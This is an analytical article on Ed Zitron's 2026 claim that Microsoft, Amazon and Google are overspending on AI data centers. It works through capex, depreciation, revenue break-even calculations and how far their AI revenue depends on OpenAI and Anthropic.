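# Ed Zitron's warning that the AI spending boom is unsustainable

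## What Zitron said, and the argument behind it

Ed Zitron is an English writer, podcaster and public relations executive, and a prominent critic of the AI industry. In an interview that Bloomberg published on 31 July 2026, he argued that Microsoft, Amazon and Google are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers that mainly serve two customers: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Both companies lose money. In his view, investors hold shares in Microsoft, Amazon and Google because they mistakenly believe demand for AI is broad. *The AI Demand Bubble* (Zitron, 2026), published in his newsletter four days later, sets out the argument at greater length.

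### Who Zitron is

Zitron began as a video games journalist in Britain and moved into public relations in the late 2000s. He founded the agency EZPR in 2013 and wrote two books about public relations. He launched his newsletter, *Where's Your Ed At*, in 2020, and it had more than 50,000 subscribers by February 2025. He also hosts a podcast, *Better Offline*. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site that published a detailed account of the Bloomberg interview, gives his title as chief executive of EZ Primary Research.

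His view of AI grew out of a 2023 newsletter issue called "The Rot Economy", in which he argued that technology companies put growth ahead of everything else, at the expense of invention and of their own users. In the August essay he applies the same idea to the data center boom, arguing that the big cloud companies have run out of ways to grow fast and that AI spending hides it. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank that had him on its podcast, credits him as among the first to call AI a bubble. He has also predicted dates that proved too early, and a June 2026 episode of The Newcomer Podcast's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered* has a chapter titled "Ed Admits He Got the Timing Wrong".

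Some of his work is original reporting. He obtained OpenAI's audited accounts and reported on them for the *Financial Times*, including a loss of $20.9 billion in 2025. Most of his output is commentary, which he sells through a premium subscription. It costs $70 a year and includes a weekly issue, usually 10,000 to 18,000 words long, with studies of Nvidia, Oracle and the finances of the AI companies. *Running Dry* (Zitron, 2026), his 3 November 2026 piece on the same subject, opens with a discount offer. He therefore has a commercial interest in his argument, though the companies he attacks have a much larger one in the opposite argument. Many of his figures come from bank analysts and company filings, which other people can check.

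### How a cloud business earns money

Zitron's argument involves a few business terms. A *hyperscaler* is a company that runs very large data centers and rents out computing. Here the word covers Microsoft, Amazon and Google, whose cloud businesses are Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud. Meta builds on a similar scale but rents out little or none of its capacity. An *AI lab* is a company that develops frontier AI models, and "the two labs" here means OpenAI and Anthropic. *Compute* is the processing capacity a lab needs to train its models and run them for users.

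A cloud customer rents machines in a provider's data center and pays for what it uses, by the hour or under a long contract. The provider pays for the building and the chips first and collects rent for years afterward. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, lists three reasons this business works better at large scale. Big data centers cost less per unit of computing. Sharing the same systems among many customers reduces maintenance labor. And a provider that pools "diverse customer, geographic, and application demand patterns" can keep its machines busy, because demand from different customers peaks at different times.

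That last advantage weakens when a whole site serves one tenant. Zitron says Microsoft has given its Fairwater data centers over entirely to OpenAI, and Amazon has done the same for Anthropic with Project Rainier in Indiana. A single large tenant can be excellent business if it signs a long contract and pays, but the provider is then exposed to that tenant's risk.

*Capital expenditure*, or capex, is money that a company spends on lasting assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Accountants deduct the cost from profit gradually, over the years in which they expect the asset to be useful, and the yearly deduction is called *depreciation*. *Free cash flow*, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, falls by the full amount as soon as the company pays. A company can therefore report a profit while its free cash flow is negative. In the second quarter of 2026 Amazon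 reported net income of $62.6 billion, helped by $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains that came mostly from its stake in Anthropic. Over the twelve months to June its free cash flow was negative $7.6 billion.

A *run rate* is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Microsoft (2026) said in its results for January to March that its AI business had passed an annual run rate of $37 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month, up 123% on the year before. This is more than Microsoft earned from AI in the preceding twelve months, because a business growing that fast earns much less at the start of the period than at the end.

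"AI revenue" has no standard definition. A hyperscaler can earn it by renting chips in bulk to a lab, by selling AI features inside office software, as Microsoft does with Copilot, and by charging other companies each time they use a model through a service such as Azure Foundry, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex. The model often belongs to one of the labs. Zitron objects that Microsoft, Amazon and Google mix chip rental and model use inside those services, so outsiders cannot tell them apart. The difficulty is real, because a bank that uses Claude through Bedrock is Amazon's customer on paper but came for Anthropic's product.

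### The week of good results

Zitron gave the interview and wrote the essay in response to news about Microsoft. On 29 July, Microsoft (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $90.0 billion, up 18%. Azure grew 43%, and its revenue for the fiscal year passed $100 billion for the first time. Microsoft's shares had lost nearly 30% since October 2025 because investors doubted that the AI spending would ever pay off. The day after the report, they rose by as much as 17%, adding about $480 billion to the company's market value (Gerut, 2026, *Microsoft's stock has biggest one-day gain since 2008*). Huamani (2026), in *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*, quoted an investment strategist who thought investors were now willing to accept that "the spending is buying something real."

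Alphabet, Google's parent, published its results on 22 July and raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Amazon reported on 30 July that AWS had grown 37%. Axios covered Amazon's results under the headline *Amazon revenue soars as AI investments pay off* (2026), the kind of headline that Zitron went on to attack.

The companies said they could not build fast enough. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company would spend $220 billion in 2026 and still lack the capacity to meet demand that year and, he believed, in 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Jassy could be right about the shortage and Zitron still right about the customers if most of the unfilled orders come from the two labs.

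### The interview and the essay

Zitron had been making the same case for months. In March he published the essay *The AI Industry Is Lying To You* (2026). On 9 July, *It's the kayfabe of a tech industry that really has run out* (Corden, 2026) reported Zitron's view that Microsoft was building for demand that did not exist. Before the July results came out, he also told Windows Central, in *"Decrepit, disconnected, and directionless," we spoke to Ed Zitron on Microsoft's chances*, that the two labs were lifting the hyperscalers' revenues "to a level that I really should look into!"

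In a Bloomberg interview at the end of July, Zitron cited estimates from UBS and Barclays of how much Google Cloud and Microsoft's cloud business earn from the two labs, PPC Land reports. He told the hosts that the labs need a constant supply of new capital and that any interruption would be the first domino to fall. A host asked whether the hyperscalers had failed to do their due diligence. Zitron answered that they had done it, in the sense that they decided to create their largest customers and own large parts of them. By 2 August the video had more than 420,000 views.

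Bloomberg titled the video "Zitron: 'Everyone Has Been Sold a Lie' on AI", and people have since attributed that wording to him. He was more hedged on the recording, saying, "Everyone is being sold what I consider kind of a lie." He added that it was "kind of a scandal". The conversation touched on Enron and WorldCom, two companies that collapsed in accounting frauds in the early 2000s, with an explicit caveat that nobody was alleging comparable conduct.

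The essay, which appeared within four days of Zitron's "kind of a lie" remark, is angrier. He addresses it to anyone who has put money into the hyperscalers or the wider AI industry, and tells them near the top, "I think you're being sold a lie," linking the phrase to the Bloomberg video. Further down he drops the "I think" and accuses all three hyperscalers outright of lying to their shareholders about AI. He writes that they have "swindled investors, the media, and even the analysts themselves".

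### The argument in five claims

Without the invective, the interview and the essay make one argument, and it has five parts.

1. **The spending needs very large revenue to pay off.** In the interview Zitron put the requirement at more than $1.6 trillion a year for all the data centers that were in planning or under construction in February 2026. The essay sets a lower bar for the hyperscalers themselves: without the two labs, AI would have to become a business at least the size of Azure, at $100 billion a year, and the companies would also have to stop spending on capex.
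2. **Most AI revenue comes from two customers.** Zitron reads analysts' estimates as giving the two labs more than 70% of it. At Microsoft, OpenAI alone accounts for "around 70%", as Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported.
3. **The sellers partly fund those customers.** Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested in one or both of the labs, and the labs spend heavily on the investors' own clouds. The usual name for this is *circular financing*.
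4. **The labs cannot pay from their own income.** "They do not pay their bills out of existing cash flow," Zitron said on Bloomberg. He expects their computing commitments to outrun even very fast growth: in the essay he argues that a run rate of $100 billion each would not be enough.
5. **No other demand would replace them.** Zitron estimates that customers other than AI labs buy less than $30 billion of AI compute from the three hyperscalers, and he calls even that figure almost certainly too high.

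Some of these claims are factual and others depend on forecasts. The labs' past losses are facts, as are the identities of the customers and their shareholders. The companies have records of who those customers and shareholders are, which filings and analysts' models partly reveal. The claim that the labs cannot pay is a forecast about how fast their revenue will grow, what computing will cost and how long investors will stay patient. The revenue requirement is a calculation based on assumptions about how much of the planned capacity will be finished and how much each unit of it must earn.

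With the last claim, Zitron moves from an estimate to a prediction. How much computing other customers buy today is a factual question, though a hard one. But he then writes in the essay that "if there isn't demand today, it won't magically appear tomorrow", which no accounts can establish. When Windows Central asked him what the industry would look like in five years, he was more modest: "These are all guesses, and I can't append them to any time period." Without a date, his forecast is hard to refute and gives an investor little to act on.

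Zitron's argument depends on two forecasts, that the labs will fall short and that the machines will then stand idle. If the labs grow enough to pay their bills, the hyperscalers will have backed the right customers early. Even if the labs fail, the loss will fall mostly on their shareholders if other buyers take over the machines at a decent price. The other claims are less important to the argument. Customer concentration isn't ruinous by itself, since a supplier with two enormous customers can prosper for decades if both pay. Circular financing makes the growth look healthier than it is and ties the seller's fate to the buyer's, but the conclusion would hold without it.

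### What the word "lie" adds

All five claims could be true without anyone having lied, because executives can make a bad bet in good faith and describe it honestly. Calling it a lie further accuses the companies of knowingly giving investors a false picture. That accusation needs its own evidence, including a misleading statement or omission and some sign that the people responsible knew it was misleading.

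Zitron's evidence is mostly what the companies have not disclosed. He writes that none of the three has broken out its AI revenue, and that Microsoft published the $37 billion run rate in the spring but gave no update in July. He is right about the missing update, but the complaint goes too far for Amazon, which reported an annualized rate of $25 billion for its AI and chip businesses that week, according to Axios. Still, a company chooses which run rate to report and defines what counts toward it, and the figure does not show who the customers are.

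Zitron's accusation of deception is weaker when it comes to customers. Microsoft's annual report put OpenAI's contribution at $24.1 billion for the fiscal year, and Gerut reported the figure on 30 July, the day before Bloomberg published the interview. The same article cited analysts' estimate that OpenAI had produced roughly half of Azure's growth. Investors could therefore read in the business press how much Microsoft depended on OpenAI during the rally that Zitron attributes to deception. His own figures for Google come from UBS, a bank that sells its research to investors.

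Zitron writes that "a properly-regulated market" would force the companies to disclose how much of their revenue comes from the two labs, which partly concedes that present rules do not. US accounting standards require a company to report any single customer that accounts for at least 10% of its total revenue. OpenAI's $24.1 billion was about 7% of Microsoft's $331.8 billion, although it was nearly a quarter of Azure's revenue by one analyst's estimate. A customer can therefore account for a large share of the part of the business that moves the share price and still fall below the threshold for the company as a whole. This is a good argument for a stricter rule, but it does not show that anyone broke the existing one.

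Zitron also doesn't settle what the executives believe. In one passage he allows that they "may believe — or hope" that the demand exists, but in another he thinks "they're well aware that there isn't diverse demand". Only the second would make them liars. He infers it from the estimates and the scale of the spending, but people who sincerely expected the demand to arrive would also have approved that spending.

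## What the data centers cost and how much they must earn

Zitron's claim that the data centers must earn more than $1.6 trillion a year depends on what a site costs, how many years its machines bring in revenue, how much of the rent the owner keeps and how many of the announced sites are finished. His estimate for each site is reasonable, even a little low, but he overestimates the number of sites.

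### Capital expenditure in 2026

According to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion of capital expenditure between July and September 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. They spent about $250 billion in all of 2024. They also raised their spending plans as the year went on.

| Company | July–September 2026 | 2026 plan, as of January | 2026 plan, as of October |
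|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $210 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's quarterly figure is the total minus the other three. Its financial year ends in June, so its plan is the hardest to line up with the rest.

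The companies have not given spending totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined trillion dollars. Alphabet could not easily change its plans now, because by the end of September it had signed future purchase commitments of $924 billion.

Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's total includes its warehouses and delivery network, and AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion, or 65%. (Fitzgerald gives the share as over 73%, which does not match his own figures.) AWS also buys equipment for storage, databases and ordinary computing. Alphabet says that the "vast majority" of its spending went into technical infrastructure to support its AI investments, but it gives no figure for AI alone. Any total for "AI capex" therefore involves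 some guesswork. In the August essay, Zitron says Microsoft, Amazon and Google have spent $994 billion on AI chips and data centers, including $429.5 billion by Amazon. If a third of Amazon's money went to other things, the total would fall to about $850 billion.

The totals also leave out some AI spending. Meta owns only 20% of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, which should cost $41 billion. Most of that cost will appear in Meta's accounts as rent, which it will start paying in 2028 and 2029.

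### How a dollar of capex reaches profit

Suppose a company pays $60 billion for servers and expects to use them for six years, so it records $10 billion a year in depreciation. The servers bring in $18 billion a year and cost $7.2 billion a year to run, which leaves an annual profit of $0.8 billion after depreciation. Shareholders see that profit as a rise in earnings. But over six years the company gets back $64.8 billion after running costs on the $60 billion it spent, a return of about 2% a year, far below what shareholders expect from a technology company.

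If the servers become useless after four years, the company will have reported four years of small profits and must then write off the remaining $20 billion at once. Until then, its accounts look the same as those of a company whose servers last six years.

A company also doesn't start depreciating a building or server until it is ready for use, so chips waiting for an unfinished building don't yet reduce its reported profit. When spending doubles every year, most of the cost has yet to be deducted from profit.

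Alphabet's third quarter shows how far depreciation can lag behind capital spending. Capital expenditure rose 114%, while depreciation rose 49% to $8.4 billion and operating income rose 30% to $40.6 billion, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Capital expenditure was about six times the depreciation charged against profit.

About 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and network equipment, which have useful lives of six years, and the rest went to data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. If the data centers average 20 years, that quarter's spending will eventually add about $1.6 billion to each quarter's depreciation, and five such quarters would nearly double the current depreciation charge.

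Data center costs have begun to affect Microsoft's results. In the year to June 2026, revenue at its Intelligent Cloud division, which includes Azure, rose 30%, while the cost of providing the division's services rose 44%. The division's operating income still grew 28%.

Zitron is therefore right that July's good results could not prove the spending was paying off, though they also could not prove that it wasn't.

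### How long the machines last

The companies choose the useful lives of their equipment themselves, within what their auditors will accept. Alphabet uses six years for servers. Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022. Amazon went to six in 2024 and a year later cut some of its equipment back to five, citing the pace of AI development. In the same month as Amazon's cut, Meta, which was buying similar equipment, lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half years.

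In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, estimates that a large AI campus of 200 megawatts costs $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. Computing equipment is therefore about two-thirds of the cost. Builders measure a campus by the electrical power it can draw, and one of this size uses about as much electricity in a year as 170,000 average American households. At that rate, a gigawatt, which is 1,000 megawatts, costs about $41 billion.

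Most people who think six years is too long accept that a chip can run for that long but doubt that it will be worth running. *AI Compute Financings*, by the credit rating agency KBRA, points out that a well-placed data center with access to scarce power can stay valuable for decades, while its chips can lose their economic relevance much faster as newer ones do more work per watt. Many sites are short of power, so if a new chip does twice the work on the same electricity, a working old chip is taking up a power connection that could earn twice as much. The owner will scrap the old chip once the extra income covers the price of the replacement. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* allows only three years in its cost comparison, on the grounds that data center chips often last no longer.

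Those who defend a six-year lifespan for AI chips point to older chips still in use. Nvidia says its Ampere generation, released in 2020, is still popular and heavily used. Owners can move older chips from training new models to less demanding work, such as running small models for customers. While computing is scarce, they can rent out almost any working chip. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has raised its own estimate from five years to six.

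However, the defenders' evidence comes from a shortage, when customers use old chips because they cannot get new ones. Once new chips are available, the old ones are the first to sit idle. The useful life therefore depends on how much demand there is, which is what Zitron disputes. If he is right that few customers exist beyond the two labs, six years is also too long, though it may be cautious if the shortage lasts.

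For now, the choice modestly affects reported profit. Doubling Alphabet's entire depreciation charge for the third quarter would have cut its operating income by about a fifth. The effect on profit will grow as the new equipment comes into use, but the choice doesn't affect cash.

### What $100 billion must earn

To judge an investment that pays back over several years, an analyst can work out the yearly revenue that would just recover the cost and a fair return:

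R = C × [r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)] / m

R is the revenue needed each year, C is the cost, r is the return that investors require, n is the useful life in years, and m is the share of revenue left after running costs such as electricity, staff and repairs, but before depreciation. The part in square brackets is the fixed yearly payment, per dollar borrowed, that would repay a loan with interest over n years, as with a mortgage. Dividing by m raises the required revenue, because the owner keeps only part of each dollar that customers pay.

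To recover $100 billion over six years at a required return of 10%, the owner must earn $23 billion a year after running costs. If running costs take 40% of revenue (m = 0.6), that requires revenue of $38 billion a year. The table shows the yearly revenue needed on $100 billion for other values.

| Useful life | m = 0.4 | m = 0.6 | m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $101 billion | $67 billion | $50 billion |
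| 5 years | $66 billion | $44 billion | $33 billion |
| 6 years | $57 billion | $38 billion | $29 billion |

The required return matters less than the useful life. Accepting a 5% return instead of 10% lowers the six-year figure from $38 billion to $33 billion. Keeping the 10% return but cutting the life from six years to three raises the figure from $38 billion to $67 billion.

No company publishes m for AI computing, but Google Cloud's results can be used to set limits for a whole cloud business. Google Cloud made $11.1 billion of operating income on $30.7 billion of revenue in the third quarter, a margin of 36% after depreciation, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Even if all $8.4 billion of Alphabet's depreciation fell on the cloud business, adding it back would raise the margin to only 63%. So m for Google Cloud is between 0.36 and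 0.63, and 0.6 is near the top of that range.

A landlord that rents chips in bulk to one large customer should keep a larger share of its revenue, because it needs few salespeople and writes little software. Running one gigawatt around the clock for a year takes 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost about $700 million at eight cents each. Maintenance, staff, insurance and property tax might bring the total to between $2 billion and $3.5 billion. With rent of $12 billion, m would be between 0.7 and 0.8. An assumption of 0.6 is therefore high for a full-service cloud and a little low for bulk rental.

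The table assumes that all the money went on servers, but buildings last longer and so need less revenue each year. Alphabet's mix is 65% servers and 35% buildings. With that mix, if servers last six years, buildings last 20 and m is 0.6, each $100 billion spent needs about $32 billion in revenue a year. If the servers last only three years, it needs $50 billion.

Two simplifying assumptions in the formula make the investment look better. The first is that revenue stays level for the whole period, although rents usually fall as chips age. The second is that money starts coming back within a year. Each further year of delay raises the required revenue by 10%, because investors want a return for that year too.

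### The 190 gigawatts

In June, Zitron (2026) based the $1.6 trillion figure in *AI Is Slowing Down* on 190 gigawatts of planned data centers, a total the research firm Sightline Climate had published in February. Cooling and other overheads use part of a site's power, so he divides by 1.3, which leaves about 146 gigawatts for the computers. He multiplies that by $12 million a year per megawatt, roughly what a customer pays to rent AI computing. The result is about $1.75 trillion a year, which he states as more than $1.6 trillion.

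Zitron's rent of $12 million per megawatt is plausible. Stock Alarm's *What Is One Megawatt of AI Worth?*, a calculator for investors, uses the same figure, taken from the middle of a $10 million to $15 million range that it credits to Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis. But it applies the figure to all the power the site draws, including cooling. On that basis, Zitron would not have needed to divide by 1.3, and his total would have been nearly $2.3 trillion.

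SemiAnalysis puts the price much higher, at up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year, for large blocks of computing capacity available soon. At that price, a site could earn back its whole construction cost in about a year. But the price reflects a shortage, and it would be very unlikely to last if another 190 gigawatts came online.

Multiplying capacity by rent gives what the owners would collect if every site were full, not what they need to earn. Using Van Nieuwerburgh's costs, and assuming that equipment lasts six years, buildings last 20 and m is 0.6, a gigawatt must bring in about $13.3 billion a year. Zitron's total works out at $9.2 billion per gigawatt, so he has, if anything, underestimated how much each site must earn.

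With the same costs, an owner's profit depends heavily on how long the chips last. At a rent of $12 billion a year per gigawatt, an owner whose equipment lasts six years breaks even by keeping 66 cents of every dollar of rent after operating costs. If the equipment lasts three years, recovering the investment takes $12.8 billion a year, which is more than the entire rent, so the owner would lose money even if electricity and labor were free.

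Zitron's figures for construction costs are less consistent. In *Where's Your Ed At* in May, he cited analysts' estimates of $42 million to $44 million per megawatt, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's figure. In June he used Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's statement that a gigawatt costs $80 billion to $100 billion, and concluded that 190 gigawatts would cost between $9.5 trillion and $15 trillion. But Huang's prices give a total of $15 trillion to $19 trillion, and Van Nieuwerburgh's would give about $7.8 trillion. If Huang is right about the next generation of sites, rents per gigawatt will also have to rise substantially, which they may, because the newer chips do more work per megawatt.

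The August essay makes a firmer version of the argument, based on chip sales instead of announcements. Huang expects to sell $1 trillion of AI processors through the end of 2027. Zitron calculates that this amounts to about 40 gigawatts of capacity, which would need $435 billion of revenue a year. He compares that with analysts' forecasts of about $304 billion of AI revenue at Microsoft, Amazon and Google in their 2027 financial years. But the comparison is lopsided, because the $304 billion leaves out revenue at Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nvidia's many other customers, and because chips shipped in late 2027 will earn most of their money in 2028 or later.

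### How many of the sites will open

A developer can announce a campus before it has a power connection, a tenant or a loan. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks more than 350 campuses of over 100 megawatts each announced since early 2021. The largest proposals include their own off-grid power plants. The trade newsletter Data Center Richness reports that some projects have been delayed or canceled, and that local opposition has derailed tens of billions of dollars' worth of large campuses.

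Developers are unlikely to build everything they have planned, because a large campus can need more power than the local grid has to spare. The International Energy Agency projects that the world's data centers will roughly double their electricity use by 2030, to about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year. The increase of roughly 500 terawatt-hours a year equals about 57 gigawatts running day and night. Zitron's 190 gigawatts at full power would use more than three times as much.

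Others expect much faster building. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast that the world will add 50 gigawatts in 2027 alone, about as much as all the data centers that existed at the end of 2024. They count 60 gigawatts under construction and identify over 24 gigawatts due in 2027 at 40 large campuses, most of them more than half finished. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells the data behind the forecast, but it tracks individual buildings, which is better evidence than a list of announcements. The investor Brad Gerstner looked at an earlier version of the forecast, which was 43 gigawatts, and guessed that builders would complete about 25.

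Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate is higher still, with 183 gigawatts of data center capacity finished in the United States by 2032 and another 118 later. Spending would average 3.6% of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than railroads, electrification or highways took during their booms.

Even Gerstner's 25 gigawatts a year would total 100 gigawatts from 2027 to 2030. That fits the energy agency's path only if the sites draw little more than half their rated power. A reasonable range for new capacity by 2030 is therefore 57 to 100 gigawatts, or more if SemiAnalysis is right. The owners would need to collect about $520 billion to $920 billion a year at Zitron's $9.2 billion per gigawatt, or about $760 billion to $1.3 trillion at the break-even rate of $13.3 billion.

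So $1.6 trillion is too high for this decade on most construction forecasts. But it is too high by less than the cut in gigawatts suggests, because each gigawatt needs more revenue than Zitron allowed. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also don't have to earn all of it, because the total covers every owner, including Chinese companies and Meta, which uses its machines mainly to improve its own services and sell advertising. It is still a great deal of money. In May, Zitron added up the latest annual revenue of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta from all their products and got $1.6 trillion.

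The more data centers open, the more the industry has to earn, which is awkward for both sides of the argument about construction. Investors who trust the fastest forecasts must also believe in the largest revenues, while the skeptics' view that the sites will never open implies that the industry has to earn less.

Delays save the companies little money. When Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October, it blamed outside suppliers for delivering capacity late. Zitron says AI data centers take 18 to 36 months to build. A company that buys its chips early and then waits a year for power loses a year in which those chips were the best on the market.

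### The ten-year payback

Zitron also does a calculation for Microsoft alone. Analysts expect it to spend $186 billion on capex in the financial year to June 2027, and to earn $18.7 billion that year from AI customers other than OpenAI and Anthropic. Zitron concludes that, at that rate, Microsoft would take a decade to repay a single year's spending, even if it had no other costs.

The $186 billion pays for everything Microsoft builds, including data centers for OpenAI and for ordinary Azure customers, but the $18.7 billion excludes the rent that the two labs pay. If the labs provide 74% of Microsoft's AI revenue, as the bank Wells Fargo estimates, its full AI revenue is about $72 billion. Dividing $186 billion by that gives 2.6 years, or 4.3 years after running costs if m is 0.6. At that rate, the equipment can earn back its cost if it lasts six years, though with little time to spare, but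 not if it lasts only three.

Zitron acknowledges that readers might call the calculation unfair, since the labs are unlikely to fail within the year. It is still somewhat useful for showing what would happen if they did fail and nobody else rented their machines.

Timing is a separate problem. In a growing business, this year's revenue comes from equipment the company bought in earlier years. Suppose every $100 a builder spends brings in $40 of revenue a year for six years, starting the following year. If m is 0.6, the investment returns about 11.5% a year, which is sound. Now suppose the builder doubles its spending every year.

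| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | $100 | $200 | $400 | $800 |
| Revenue | $0 | $40 | $120 | $280 |

In year 4 the builder spends almost three times what it earns, and the ratio of spending to revenue will stay near 2.5 as long as the doubling continues. If construction takes one more year, the ratio settles at about five, while the return falls only to about 9%. Yet every investment in the table is a good one, and once the builder holds its spending at $800 a year, its annual revenue climbs to $1,920.

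This undermines the rule in Zitron's August essay that AI bets cannot pay off while companies spend at least three times their AI revenue on capex every year. He emphasizes Amazon, which plans to spend seven times its estimated AI revenue in 2026. Excluding warehouses, the multiple is about five. AWS's capex in the third quarter was double that of a year earlier, and a sound builder growing at that rate with a two-year construction time would have much the same ratio. A builder wasting its money could have it too, so the ratio doesn't show whether the spending is sound.

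In May, Zitron had estimated that less than half of the $800 billion or more that the hyperscalers had spent over three years had turned into working capacity. If he was right, all their AI revenue so far comes from less than half of that spending, which also weakens the argument based on the ratio.

A fairer test is to compare the growth in AI revenue with the previous year's capex, and Zitron's articles contain the numbers for Microsoft. He estimates its AI revenue at $17.9 billion in the 2025 financial year, and Wells Fargo puts it at $34.5 billion in 2026. The increase of $16.6 billion equals about $19 for every $100 of the $88.2 billion in capex that Microsoft spent in 2025. If AI revenue reaches $72 billion in 2027, the increase will be about $32 for every $100 of the $115.9 billion spent in 2026.

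The break-even figure, using Alphabet's mix of servers and buildings, was also about $32, so Microsoft would have moved from well below break-even to roughly level with it. The test is harsh because part of the capex served customers who were not buying AI, but it is also lenient because the 2027 figure is a forecast.

At the same rate, the $850 billion to $994 billion that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had spent by the summer of 2026 requires about $270 billion to $315 billion of revenue a year if servers last six years, and $430 billion to $500 billion if they last three. The forecast of $304 billion for 2027 roughly meets the six-year requirement but falls far short of the three-year one. It leaves little to cover what the companies have spent since the summer, or the larger sums they plan to spend in 2027.

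Amazon's Andy Jassy told investors in October that he believes AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Zitron puts AWS revenue at $170 billion a year, so 40% growth would add $68 billion in the first year alone. AWS is likely to spend roughly $150 billion in 2026, which would require about $48 billion in revenue at $32 for every $100 spent. If Jassy is right, the first year's growth would exceed that by about $20 billion.

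Of the $304 billion that analysts forecast for the three companies in 2027, about $197 billion would come from AI labs buying computing. The remaining $107 billion would cover between a third and two-fifths of what the spending to date requires them to earn, even if the servers last six years.

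## How much AI revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are forecast to buy $197 billion of computing from Microsoft, Amazon and Google in 2027, or 65% of the three companies' AI revenue. In his August essay, Zitron puts the labs' share at "more than 70%". Of the figures behind these percentages, only Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI comes from a company's accounts. The rest are estimates by banks and journalists. The figures support Zitron's main point that two customers provide most of the revenue. But 70% is right only for Microsoft. It is disputed for Amazon, and it is too high for Google unless one also counts Google's sales of the labs' models to other customers.

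### What Microsoft disclosed

Microsoft's annual report disclosed $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI and $6.0 billion that OpenAI still owed it at the end of June 2026. Microsoft had never published its revenue from OpenAI before, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming*. Olga Usvyatsky, an accounting researcher, suggested that OpenAI's plans to list its shares may explain the timing of the disclosure.

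The $24.1 billion includes both what OpenAI pays to rent computing from Microsoft and the share of its own sales that it gives Microsoft. Jackson Ader, an analyst at the bank KeyBanc, said he would view the revenue more favorably the more of it came from services to OpenAI rather than the benefits of Microsoft's investment. Microsoft does not publish the split, but estimates by Wells Fargo imply that the share of sales was a little under $3.9 billion, which would leave about $20 billion for computing and other services.

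### How Bloomberg reached 70%

Microsoft has published the size of its AI business only twice, most recently as the $37 billion run rate for January to March 2026. So Bloomberg had to estimate a full year of AI revenue to compare with OpenAI's $24.1 billion. It assumed the business kept growing at 123% a year, the rate Microsoft gave in the spring, and arrived at roughly $34 billion.

The result is easy to reproduce. A run rate of $37 billion is $9.25 billion a quarter, and growth of 123% a year is about 22% a quarter. Applying that growth rate to the $9.25 billion gives the figures for the other quarters.

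| Quarter | Estimated AI revenue |
|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $6.2 billion |
| October–December 2025 | $7.6 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $9.25 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.3 billion |
| Full year | $34.3 billion |

OpenAI's $24.1 billion is 70% of that total. The day after his essay appeared, Zitron presented Bloomberg's calculation as confirmation in *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70%*. The essay had relied on a May note from Wells Fargo that put Microsoft's AI revenue for the year at $34.5 billion.

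A different assumption changes the result only a little. If growth had stopped in the spring, the total would be $32.3 billion and OpenAI's share 75%. If Microsoft based its run rate on March alone, the total would be about $32 billion and OpenAI's share about the same. For OpenAI's share to fall to half, Microsoft would have had to earn $25 billion from AI between April and June, nearly three times what it earned in the previous quarter. So Bloomberg's more cautious statement that OpenAI provided "more than half" of the AI revenue is safe.

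A bigger uncertainty is that some of the $24.1 billion may not belong in Microsoft's "AI business". OpenAI also rents ordinary processors from Microsoft, and Microsoft has not published its definition of the business. If $3 billion of OpenAI's payments fell outside that definition, the share would be 61%.

### One figure, four percentages

On Microsoft's July earnings call, chief financial officer Amy Hood said that "nearly 90%" of the year's cloud revenue came from customers outside "frontier model companies" (Microsoft, 2026). A week later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI provided 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. Both can be right, because OpenAI's payments are a much larger share of AI revenue than of total cloud revenue.

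| What the $24.1 billion is compared with | Total | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| All of Microsoft's revenue | $331.8 billion | 7% |
| "Microsoft Cloud" | $214.4 billion | 11% |
| Azure | $100–106 billion | 23–24% |
| AI revenue (estimate) | about $34 billion | about 70% |

"Microsoft Cloud" is much broader than Azure. It also includes business subscriptions to Microsoft 365 (the Office programs), most of what LinkedIn sells to companies, and Dynamics 365, a line of business software. A law firm that pays for Word and Outlook counts as a cloud customer, even if it has never used AI. Zitron points this out in the essay and concludes that Hood's percentage "doesn't tell us anything".

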